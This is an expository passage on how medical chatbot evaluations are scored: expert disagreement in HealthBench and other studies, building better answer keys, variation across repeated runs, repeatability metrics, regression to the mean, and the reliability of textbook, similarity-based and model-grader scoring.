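The largest body of evidence on disagreement comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a chatbot's reply to a health question and marked whether it met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of question, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. They marked "met" 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36.

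Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the marks, a measure of how much they differ, among its possible sources. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, so not many physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% lay at the level of the individual case. Some of that remainder is disagreement, and some reflects real differences in quality between replies on which both physicians agreed. When the researchers analyzed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the case predicted it well.

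Missing information was a better clue. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

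The odds of disagreement among physicians (the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without) were 2.55 times as high for questions with missing context as for those with no uncertainty. They were no higher for questions on which medicine itself is unsettled. One possible explanation is that physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed and that a good reply should say so, but may each imagine a different patient if they don't know whether the patient is pregnant or elderly.

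Borgohain and Mariathas list several limits. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. In 94% of cases just two physicians gave a mark, so when physicians disagree there is usually no majority. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary lapses.

They also found that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over borderline ones, but this pattern partly results from how the researchers measured quality. They used the share of physicians' marks that were "met", and used the same marks to measure disagreement. When two physicians split, the share is automatically 50%. After the researchers excluded each case's own marks from its quality measure, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%.

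Experts' individual outlooks mattered much more in a study of mental health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. Although the psychiatrists had first trained together for 90 minutes, their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation for a single rater, was only 0.087 to 0.295, where values below 0.40 count as poor.

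The lowest value was for how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this colleague rated 4. Both standards are defensible, so more training in how to use the scale would not have resolved the disagreement.

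Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those raters disagreed about most, but the gap was modest. Ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder.

These results may conflict less than they seem with the 2.4% from HealthBench. Judging whether a reply meets one specific criterion leaves less room for personal philosophy than rating its empathy on a five-point scale. Reliability figures can also be low because the replies barely differ, much as kappa falls when one category is rare. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the reliability coefficient fell below zero for four models whose replies hardly varied, although the raters agreed most about those models. Low variation can't explain the psychiatrists' disagreement over a chatbot's limits,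 because that disagreement appears in the raw marks.

### Ways to build a better key

The simplest improvement is to have several experts rate each answer independently and combine their marks. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of n raters is

nr ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four raters judged how far chatbots recognized a user's delusions. Reliability was 0.82 for a single rater and 0.95 for the average of four. One rater gave consistently higher marks than the others, and taking the median removed most of that effect. For the three psychiatrists, averaging raised overall reliability only from 0.27 to 0.53. Reaching 0.95 would take about 52 psychiatrists, and their average would still be a compromise between conflicting standards.

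In adjudication, another expert settles the disagreements, or the original experts settle them through discussion. This can uncover errors that everyone missed at first. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbot replies about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Their first readers included medical professionals, students and AI researchers. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 passages, mostly those where the readers disagreed or where GPT-5 had flagged an error that the readers had not. A typical first reader had found only about a fifth of the errors that the adjudicated keys listed.

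GPT-5's score as an error detector depended heavily on the choice of key. Only 2% of the errors it flagged counted as real against a key made only of passages on which all first readers agreed, compared with 90% against either adjudicated key. The 90% figure is inflated because the adjudicators had received GPT-5's own findings and comments, and new runs that had not contributed to the key scored lower. A key corrected with one model's help is therefore better used to test a different model.

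Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Two medical experts judging the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Adjudication is sometimes inconclusive. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had three experts review 101 examples where older human labels for unhelpful thinking patterns conflicted with new model-made ones. The experts' choices split almost evenly between the two sets, and the paper concluded that the review could neither prove nor disprove either set.

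Researchers can also test a key on doctors. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second physician reviewed each of 2,500 Chinese cases, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that remained after screening. Each case has a rubric of 30 criteria. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that the answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, or 34%. The rubrics evidently list much more than a doctor would normally write. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, met 40% to 52% of the criteria, which is low in isolation but higher than the doctors' score. The comparison is only rough, because a model graded the models' answers and physicians graded the physicians'. The team had also removed cases on which three earlier models did well, which lowers scores.

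For questions with more than one right answer, a key can specify an acceptable range. MedCalc-Bench accepts numbers within 5% of its answer, and a triage key could accept either of two neighboring levels. Ye and colleagues also gave credit for "cannot be calculated" when the note lacked the necessary facts. However, the range must be medically justified. In the methadone example, a range from 376 to 960 mg would accept hundreds of values that neither rule produces, so it would be better to list the two answers or name the guideline in the question.

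Finally, researchers can preserve the disagreement by publishing every expert's mark and reporting scores separately for settled and disputed cases. Jafari and colleagues favor methods that do this, because an average hides the psychiatrists' different standards. But a dissenting mark may be a slip or rest on a withdrawn guideline, in which case it should be corrected. Experts need to record their reasons, because the mark alone doesn't show whether it reflects an error or a different standard.

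### Does disagreement among experts set a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas call physician disagreement a "structural ceiling" on performance. HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, so it may seem that no system could do better.

A system can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 80% of physicians would mark a reply "met". Two physicians chosen at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system that answers "met" would agree with a random physician 80% of the time, and with the majority of a large panel almost always. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, roughly the rate in HealthBench, a system that matched every unanimous pair would also match one of the two marks in each remaining case, and so agree with about 89% of individual marks.

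Models sometimes agree with a group of people more closely than the people agree among themselves. Jin and colleagues had three annotators with biomedical training rate 100 claims on a five-point scale and then discuss their differences. The annotators' original ratings matched the eventual consensus on 54, 57 and 69 claims. Labels from a vote of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and o3-mini matched it on 74. The claims came from a set that kept only claims on which the models had reached a consensus, which probably made them easier for the models. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine, in which a model's ratings of images agreed with the majority of four people more closely than any two of the people agreed with each other.

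*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, explains that a model can agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with one another, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. This closer agreement doesn't make the model a better judge than the experts. A fair comparison measures the model and one expert against the same consensus of the other experts.

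Expert disagreement therefore limits how often a system can match individual experts' marks, but not how accurate it can be. A system can be right in every case on which the experts split, and a later biopsy can confirm this by showing what the patient had. Without such evidence, we can't tell from a score near the limit whether the system could still improve.

Supplying the missing context might raise the limit, but a rough estimate from the HealthBench data suggests that most of the disagreement would remain. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of the cases with uncertainty labels. The rate was 28.0% for questions with missing context and 13.2% for questions without uncertainty. If full context brought the first rate down to the second, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, which would remove nearly a third of the disagreement. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody has added context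 to these questions and had physicians mark them again, and questions with missing context may differ in other ways.

Experts may agree more often when a question includes all the relevant details. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) offers some support for this from psychiatry. Two psychiatrists read case notes in stages, and most of their disagreements were about whether a note contained enough information to make a diagnosis. But a test that supplies every detail can't measure whether a chatbot notices that something is missing. To test this, researchers can leave the question incomplete and add a criterion to the key, for example that the reply must ask whether the patient is pregnant.

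The psychiatrists who disagreed about a chatbot's limits had read the same replies but wanted different things from them, so more context would not have helped. They would probably have given the same marks under a narrower criterion, such as "states that it is an AI". They would still have disagreed about whether a good reply needs that statement, but they would have done so when writing the key rather than when scoring the replies.

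## What can a single run show, and what do repeated runs add?

Even with a perfect key, a score from one run covers only one of the replies the chatbot might have given to each question. Repeated runs show how much the replies vary and whether the chatbot makes mistakes on the same questions every time.

### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a patient describes chest pain and the reply so far is "You should see a doctor". If the model gives "today" a probability of 0.7 and "soon" a probability of 0.3, about three runs in ten will use the less urgent word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word can change the rest of the reply.

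A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, yet identical questions often produce different replies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), engineers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

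The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks highest when two are almost equally likely. The reply a patient gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

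The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. A later version of this approach slowed the software by 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that replies also diverge with numerical precision, hardware and software settings, so two laboratories may get different replies from the same open model. Researchers who test a public chatbot cannot control any of these conditions.

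The company may also change the model between runs. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, between April 1 and 22, 2026. OpenAI had last updated it on March 16 without changing its name, so a study with runs before and after that date would have tested two models under one name. OpenAI listed that update in its release notes, but companies don't announce every change. Runs spread over several weeks may therefore mix chance variation with changes to the model. Runs on a single day avoid this problem, but they are weaker evidence of what patients will get next month.

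Web search adds another source of variation. Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website, three times each, with web search on. Any two replies to the same question shared only 17% to 18% of the web pages cited in either. The medical content was more stable, with about 62% overlap in the diagnoses, tests, referrals and other clinical concepts that the replies added to the question.

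Replies also depend on how the user reaches the model. Researchers often use an API, a programming interface that lets them submit questions automatically, while patients use the website or app. Pu and colleagues matched the settings as closely as they could and still found large differences. GPT-5.3's replies included a request for more information from the user in 54% of runs through the API and 76% on the website. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 77% through the API and 52% on the website. Because the two models differed in opposite directions, researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results.

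In August 2026 the team repeated the GPT-5.3 test in ChatGPT Health, a special mode for health questions. The mode switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions, because the other eight were about someone else's health. So a parent asking about a child may get a differently configured chatbot from a patient asking about themselves. The team also used new conversations without stored memories, linked medical records or personal instructions. Many patients have some of these in their accounts, and any of them can change a reply. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung.

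### Changes in wording

Researchers need to separate the effect of rewording a question from the variation between identical runs. If they ask each of two versions once and the replies differ, they can't tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

In March 2024, Freire, Santamaría Laorden and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating the influence of prompt formulation on the reliability and repeatability*) tested ChatGPT-4 on 30 questions about implant-supported crowns, bridges and dentures. They asked each question 30 times on its own and 30 times with a preface that told the model to imagine it was a specialist advising a general dentist and to answer "accurately and directly". Two specialists graded all 1,800 answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The two graders agreed on 94% of the answers, and a third specialist settled the rest.

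One question asked for the best material for implant restorations that replace several back teeth. All 30 answers were only partly correct without the preface and fully correct with it. But on a question about the precision of a 3D-printing method, the preface reduced the number of correct answers from 30 to 11. The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the prompts on any single question, but changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

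Repeating only one version of the materials question would never have revealed the other result. Thirty identical marks show that the model is consistent for that exact wording, but a patient will probably phrase the question differently.

### Two systems with the same score

Two hypothetical systems answer a large set of medical questions. System A has a 90% chance of being right on each question in each run. System B is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the other 10%. Both would score about 90% on a single run, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs.

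| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Right in both of 2 runs | 81% | 90% |
| Right in all of 5 runs | 59% | 90% |
| Right in at least 1 of 5 runs | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Right by majority vote of 5 runs | 99% | 90% |

The chance that A is right five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A majority vote of its five answers is right if at least three of them are. The chances of exactly five, four and three correct answers are 59.0%, 32.8% and 7.3%, so the vote has a 99.1% chance of being right. B gains nothing from a vote because its five answers to a question are either all right or all wrong.

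A patient who asks a question once has the same 10% risk of a wrong answer from either system. A's errors can turn up on any question, so if the patient asks again, a right answer will usually follow a wrong one, and the contradiction may prompt the patient to check with a doctor. B gets the same questions wrong every time, so it repeats its wrong answers to everyone who asks them. But B's errors are easier to find and fix, because researchers need only one run per question to detect them.

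Researchers need only a few runs to distinguish A from B. If p is the chance of a right answer to a question, two runs will get different marks with probability 2p(1 − p). For A this is 18%, so researchers who ask 100 questions twice should expect one right and one wrong answer on about 18 of them. For B they should find no such questions. Real chatbots fall between A and B. They always get some questions right, always get others wrong, and get the rest right only some of the time.

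Majority voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a system has a 30% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a vote of five runs lowers that chance to 16%. With free-text advice, someone also has to decide which replies count as the same answer. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), the least consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced a uniquely worded reply in up to 99% of runs, though replies with different wording can give the same advice. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran clinical tasks five times each and compared scores instead of wording. Two runs of the same question earned identical scores about 80% to 92% of the time.

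### Mean score, all-of-k and worst-of-k

Researchers who run each question k times can summarize the results in several ways:

- The mean score is the average over all questions and runs. It estimates what a patient who asks once can expect.
- All-of-k is the share of questions that the chatbot answers correctly in every one of k runs.
- Worst-of-k takes the lowest of the k scores for each question and averages these over the questions.

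When every answer is either right or wrong, all-of-k and worst-of-k are the same. Worst-of-k is more useful for answers that can earn partial credit, such as those marked against a rubric. If three replies to a question score 80%, 75% and 30%, the mean is 62% and the worst-of-3 score is 30%.

The best-known example in medicine comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' average scores had doubled within a year by then, but their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages. A model that averaged 60%, for example, would have a worst-case score of 40%. OpenAI and its competitors have since replaced the models in that test, so the figure is weak evidence about current chatbots.

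A worst-of-k score can't be interpreted without knowing k, because it can only stay the same or fall as researchers add runs. System A scores 81% with two runs, 59% with five and 19% with 16, though its mean accuracy stays at 90%. A reader who saw only the 19% might think A was usually wrong. The worst-of-k score is useful to a company that wants to know how bad the advice can get over millions of conversations, while the mean is a better guide to the risk for one patient.

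Inconsistent marking also lowers worst-of-k. If a model grader gives the same reply 80% on one reading and 60% on another, the worst score falls even when the chatbot has repeated itself word for word. Grading some replies several times lets researchers estimate how much of the variation comes from the grader. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* did this for a subset of replies.

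### What thirty runs per question show

Overlapping teams at the same Spanish university ran two dental studies in which they asked each question 30 times and published the results for each question. One is the study by Freire and colleagues. The other is the October 2025 test of ChatGPT-5 on reversible pulpitis by Llorente de Pedro and colleagues, who gave the model the clinical findings and an X-ray for each case. The table is calculated from the counts published in both studies.

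| Task | Mean score | Right in all 30 runs | Right in most runs | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulpitis: identify the diseased tooth | 97.1% | 26 of 30 cases | 29 | 0 |
| Pulpitis: diagnose the pulp | 96.6% | 23 of 30 cases | 29 | 0 |
| Pulpitis: describe the radiograph | 4.7% | 0 of 30 cases | 1 | 18 |
| Implants: question alone | 70.9% | 19 of 30 questions | 21 | 5 |
| Implants: question with preface | 78.1% | 18 of 30 questions | 23 | 2 |

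In the implant study, ChatGPT-4 behaved more like System B than System A. A system with a 71% chance of being right on each question would almost never answer any question correctly 30 times in a row, yet ChatGPT-4 did so on 19 of the 30 questions. A majority vote across runs would hardly have helped, since the model was right in most runs on 21 questions (70%), about the same as its mean score.

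The preface raised the mean score by seven points but lowered the number of questions the model always answered correctly from 19 to 18. It mostly helped with questions the model had been getting wrong, and it made a few previously consistent answers less dependable. Freire and colleagues recommend the more specific prompt because of its higher mean, but a dentist who cared most about consistency would have no reason to prefer it.

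A single run would have been especially misleading for case 6, the pulpitis case that produced most of the errors. ChatGPT-5 identified the diseased tooth in only seven of its 30 runs, so one run would have had a 23% chance of making the case look easy. A majority vote of five runs would have been right only about 9% of the time. The model also reported using the radiograph in exactly seven of the case 6 runs. If these were the same seven, as they may well be, the problem was that the model often did not use the image at all, which would be hard to discover from one wrong answer.

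### Repeatable answers can be repeatably wrong

The worst results in the pulpitis study were also among the most repeatable. When asked to list the radiographic findings that supported the diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 answered correctly in 42 of 900 runs, and 24 of those were for a single case. It was wrong every time in 18 of the 30 cases. Repeatability for this question was still 95.1%, close to the 97.0% for the pulpal diagnosis, which ChatGPT-5 almost always got right.

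This follows from how such studies calculate repeatability. They compare the marks from pairs of runs, and two runs of the same question get the same mark with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

where p is again the chance of a right answer. The result is 100% when p is 1 and also when p is 0. It reaches its lowest value, 50%, when the model is right half the time. A repeatability of 95% therefore fits a model that is nearly always right, one that is nearly always wrong, or a mixture of the two. The calculation also treats two different wrong descriptions as a match because both get the mark "incorrect". The 95.1% means that the model failed consistently, and it may have failed in a different way each time.

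The graders also marked the two parts of the description separately. For the crown of the tooth, where the decay is, the model was fully correct in 3.9% of runs. It often missed decay, misjudged its extent or placed it on the wrong part of the tooth. For the pulp and the tissue around the root, it was correct in 96.6% of runs. This high figure doesn't show that the model could read that part of the image, because those areas usually look normal in reversible pulpitis, and a stock sentence saying that nothing was wrong would also have scored well.

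An even clearer example from the implant study is a question about the most commonly reported complication of titanium base abutments, the metal parts that connect an implant to its crown. ChatGPT-4 answered incorrectly in all 30 runs without the preface and all 30 with it. A dentist who checked by asking again would have become more confident in a wrong answer. The specialists' standard could also be wrong, and more runs can't settle that.

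### When averages look stable

Many studies repeat the whole test and report how much the average score changes. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same 63 questions five times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5 on qualities such as comprehension, reasoning and potential harm. The averages barely changed between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.16 points.

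A chatbot's average score can stay stable across runs even when the scores for individual answers vary, because increases on some questions offset decreases on others. If each answer's score varies independently, the average of 63 answers varies about one-eighth as much as a single answer (the square root of 63 is 7.9). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) averaged 4.08 for comprehension, with a standard deviation of 0.09. That would be consistent with single answers typically varying by about 0.7 points, enough to matter to a patient who gets a worse answer. Researchers need to report the variation for each question, as well as for the average, to show whether single answers vary this much.

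Averages from repeated runs are still useful for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.12 for comprehension, 0.04 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This lead is smaller than the run-to-run variation in Claude's average, so another run could easily have reversed the order. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models.

In another 2026 study the order did reverse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions based on heart and diabetes guidelines, and measured how many of the models' claims were fully supported by exact quotes from the guidelines. They ran the whole test three times, using the same retrieved guideline passages each time:

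| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 78.5% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 69.0% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the first run but much lower in the next two. The paper's main results come from the first run. A model graded how well each claim was supported, so some of the variation may come from the grader. Ten of the 14 models scored higher in the second run than in the first, seven of them by more than four points. If the models' scores had varied independently, the rises and falls would probably have been more balanced. This suggests that something common to all the models, such as the grader, changed between the runs.

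*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites earlier work in which rankings from single runs reversed often enough to justify repeating them. It also notes that all the earlier medical studies of repeatability it reviews scored a single output, such as an exam answer or a triage level. But patients often ask follow-up questions, and an early difference between two conversations could grow with each reply.

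Very small repeat tests can't show much, and their figures need checking. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Touma Sawaya and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT (reported as GPT-4.1) 16 questions about a rare penile condition on November 27, 2025 and again on December 1. They report that 14 of the 16 answers (87.5%) received the same grade both times. But according to their table, the number of answers with the top grade rose from seven to ten, so at least three grades must have changed, and at most 13 of the 16 (81%) could have stayed the same.

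Some of those changes may have come from the graders. Three urologists graded each answer, and a fourth settled disagreements. The reliability of a single urologist's grade was only 0.36 in the first session and 0.33 in the second, so an equally good answer could easily have received a different grade four days later. Grading old and new answers together, in random order, would reduce this problem because the graders would apply the same standard to both.

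### Why the worst answers improved in 2023

In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), 33 physicians wrote 180 questions in their own specialties for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The physicians scored the answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct), and the average was 4.4. Thirty-six answers scored 2 or lower. The team asked ChatGPT 34 of those 36 questions again 8 to 17 days later, and the physicians scored the new answers. Scores rose on 26 questions, stayed the same on seven and fell on one, and the median rose from 2 to 4.

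One question was how long a patient should take two anti-clotting drugs after a stroke caused by a narrowed artery in the brain. On January 9, 2023, ChatGPT recommended at least a year and scored 1. On January 20, it cited guidelines recommending at least 90 days and scored 6.

Goodman and colleagues suggested that updates to the model and feedback from users could explain the improvement. An article from the researchers' own institution, Vanderbilt Health, went further, calling the result a hint that the tool can learn as it operates. In the article, Lee Wheless, a senior author of the study, suggested that asking again signals to the model that its first answer was wrong.

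But scores would have risen even if the chatbot had stayed the same, an effect called regression to the mean. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as a hard question, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur. If researchers ask System A 1,000 questions, it gets about 100 wrong. If they ask only those 100 again, it gets about 90 right, so its score on them rises from 0% to 90% even though the system hasn't changed. If they also repeated the 900 questions it got right the first time, it would get about 90 of those wrong, and its total would still be about 900 out of 1,000.

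Scoring errors have the same effect. A physician who was too harsh on the first answer is likely to be fairer to the second. The scale adds to the imbalance because a score of 1 can't go any lower.

It's harder to say whether regression to the mean explains the whole rise. If nothing changed between the two rounds, the expected new score is roughly

overall average + r × (old score − overall average)

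where r is the correlation between the scores of two runs. The 34 answers first averaged 1.6 and the new ones 3.9. With an overall average of 4.4, regression alone would explain this only if r were about 0.18, which would mean that the scores were mostly noise. With an r of 0.6, the new average would be about 2.7. Either GPT-3.5's answers and the physicians' scores were very inconsistent, or something else helped. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the physicians may have been more generous to answers that they knew were second attempts.

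None of these explanations requires the chatbot to have learned from being asked again. The team entered every question in a new chat, so the model had no record of its earlier answer. Repeating a question also gives no feedback on whether the earlier answer was good. OpenAI could have trained a later version on user feedback, but this comparison can't distinguish the effect of such an update from chance.

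Goodman and colleagues also point out that two other sets of questions, which they scored later, had higher scores. But two of the senior authors wrote and scored those questions, which may have been easier.

The team later repeated all 44 questions in one of these sets, on melanoma and cancer immunotherapy, regardless of their first scores. The average score rose from 5.2 to 5.7. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the rise, because the team didn't repeat only the low-scoring questions. But the first run used GPT-3.5, and the second, 90 days later, used GPT-4. The rise is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 answered these questions better than GPT-3.5 had, but it doesn't show whether either model improved with use.

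To test whether a chatbot has changed, researchers should repeat all the questions, or a random sample of them, and have scorers mark the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Several runs at each date would show how much scores vary by chance. If researchers repeated only the questions with the best answers, the scores would tend to fall, and an unchanged chatbot would seem to have got worse. Repeating only those with the worst answers would be just as misleading, because the scores would tend to rise.

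## Who does the scoring, and do scorers overrate plausible answers?

Every agreement score depends on a person or program deciding whether a reply matches the key. Four methods are common. A clinician can compare the reply with a guideline or textbook, software can measure how similar its text is to the key, a model grader (a language model that marks answers) can apply a rubric, or researchers can compare several chatbots' replies with one another. Each method misses different errors, so the same replies can earn very different scores.

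Ronel, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT in Orthopedic Trauma*, scored one small set of answers in several ways. They asked ChatGPT-4o seven questions about hip fractures on three days in April 2025. They compared the first set of answers with the 2025 edition of a standard textbook, Rockwood and Green's *Fractures in Adults*, and with the opinions of 57 orthopedic surgeons.

| Scoring method | Result for the seven answers |
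|---|---|
| Software: similarity of the text to the textbook | 0.88 out of 1 on average |
| ChatGPT-4o: similarity in meaning to the textbook | 0.67 out of 1 on average |
| Researchers: same treatment decision as the textbook | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Researchers: same treatment decision as most surgeons | 7 of 7 (100%) |

### A clinician compares the answer with a textbook

The clinician finds the relevant passage, works out what it and the reply each recommend, and decides whether they match. Ronel and colleagues reduced every answer to one of two options, such as a partial or a total hip replacement. This method catches direct contradictions. For a fracture that extends 2 cm below the usual area, the textbook recommends a short nail inside the bone, but ChatGPT recommended a long one. For a healthy 50-year-old with a displaced fracture near the top of the thighbone, the textbook recommends a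 hip replacement, but ChatGPT recommended screws to preserve the bone.

Reducing an answer to two options hides everything else in it, including doses, warnings and reasons. A clinician may also fail to notice outdated advice that many colleagues still follow. Both of ChatGPT's answers above matched the previous edition of the textbook, from 2019, and most of the surgeons surveyed chose the same treatments. A surgeon scoring the answers from memory could easily have marked both correct.

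It's therefore hard to say how good the seven answers were. Surgeons still debate the length of the nail, and on some questions only 50% to 60% of survey respondents chose the majority answer. The sample is also tiny, so the kappa of 0.16 for ChatGPT against the textbook has a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.72. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 0.16 for ChatGPT against the surgeons as well. According to the results, that kappa was 1, and 0.16 was the kappa for the textbook against the surgeons.

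### Software measures text similarity

The software turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its content. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ronel and colleagues made the vectors with BERT, an early language model.

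This method takes little effort and gives the same result every time. It can detect off-topic replies, but it often misses a small change in wording that reverses the advice. The two answers about the nail recommended different implants but had a similarity of 0.83, because both discussed the same fracture, bone and operation. Rewording that keeps the meaning can also lower the score. ChatGPT's three answers to the nail question had an average similarity of only 0.88 with one another, though ChatGPT rated them identical in meaning.

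The three answers that differed from the textbook on treatment or timing did get the lowest similarity scores (0.75, 0.83 and 0.85), while the other four scored from 0.89 to 0.97. If similarity were unrelated to the advice, this would happen only one time in 35. But the researchers could find a suitable cut-off only after comparing the answers by hand, and it might not work for other questions. A reader who saw only the average of 0.88 would have no reason to suspect that three of the seven answers differed from the textbook.

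Asking ChatGPT to compare the meanings worked better. It gave 0 to both contradictions, and 0.8 to an answer that recommended surgery within 24 to 48 hours when the textbook's preferred window is under 24 hours. Ronel and colleagues acknowledge that this method was circular, because ChatGPT was judging its own answers.

### A model grader marks a rubric

A model grader receives the question, the reply and a criterion, such as "advises calling an ambulance", and marks the criterion as met or not met. Software then adds up the points. The grader can recognize the same advice in different words and mark far more replies than clinicians have time to read. It can't penalize a harmful statement that no criterion covers, and it may accept an error that it would also make.

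Researchers validate a grader by comparing its marks with experts' marks. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria in total. Experts marked answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against these criteria, giving 552 marks. The same three models then graded all the answers, including their own. GPT matched the experts on 92.8% of the marks, Gemini on 93.7% and Claude on 94.6%.

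The paper doesn't report kappa, but it can be estimated from the counts. The experts marked 211 of the 552 criteria (38%) as met, so a grader that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. If the graders marked "met" about as often as the experts did, chance agreement was about 53% and kappa was between 0.85 and 0.89, which is high.

The true figures may be lower. Whenever at least two graders disagreed with an expert, a clinician reconsidered the mark. If the percentages were calculated after this review, they are partly inflated, because any changes brought the experts closer to the graders. Nobody reconsidered marks where the graders and the expert made the same mistake. The 552 marks also come from only five cases, so they are far from independent.

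Agreement was lower in a larger comparison, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which three specialists marked 108 replies about cancer of the upper throat. The model grader gave the same mark as a specialist 80.1% of the time, and the specialists agreed with one another 84.0% of the time. Agreement with the grader was lowest on criteria about the patient's current state and whether the evidence was sufficient to judge it, at 69%, the same rate at which the specialists agreed with one another on those criteria.

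The grader agreed with the specialists on safety criteria 91% of the time. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because most replies meet most safety criteria. The 30 models in the study had average safety scores between 77.5 and 97.1 out of 100, so a grader that marked every safety criterion as met would also have agreed with the specialists most of the time.

### The same answers under a different grader

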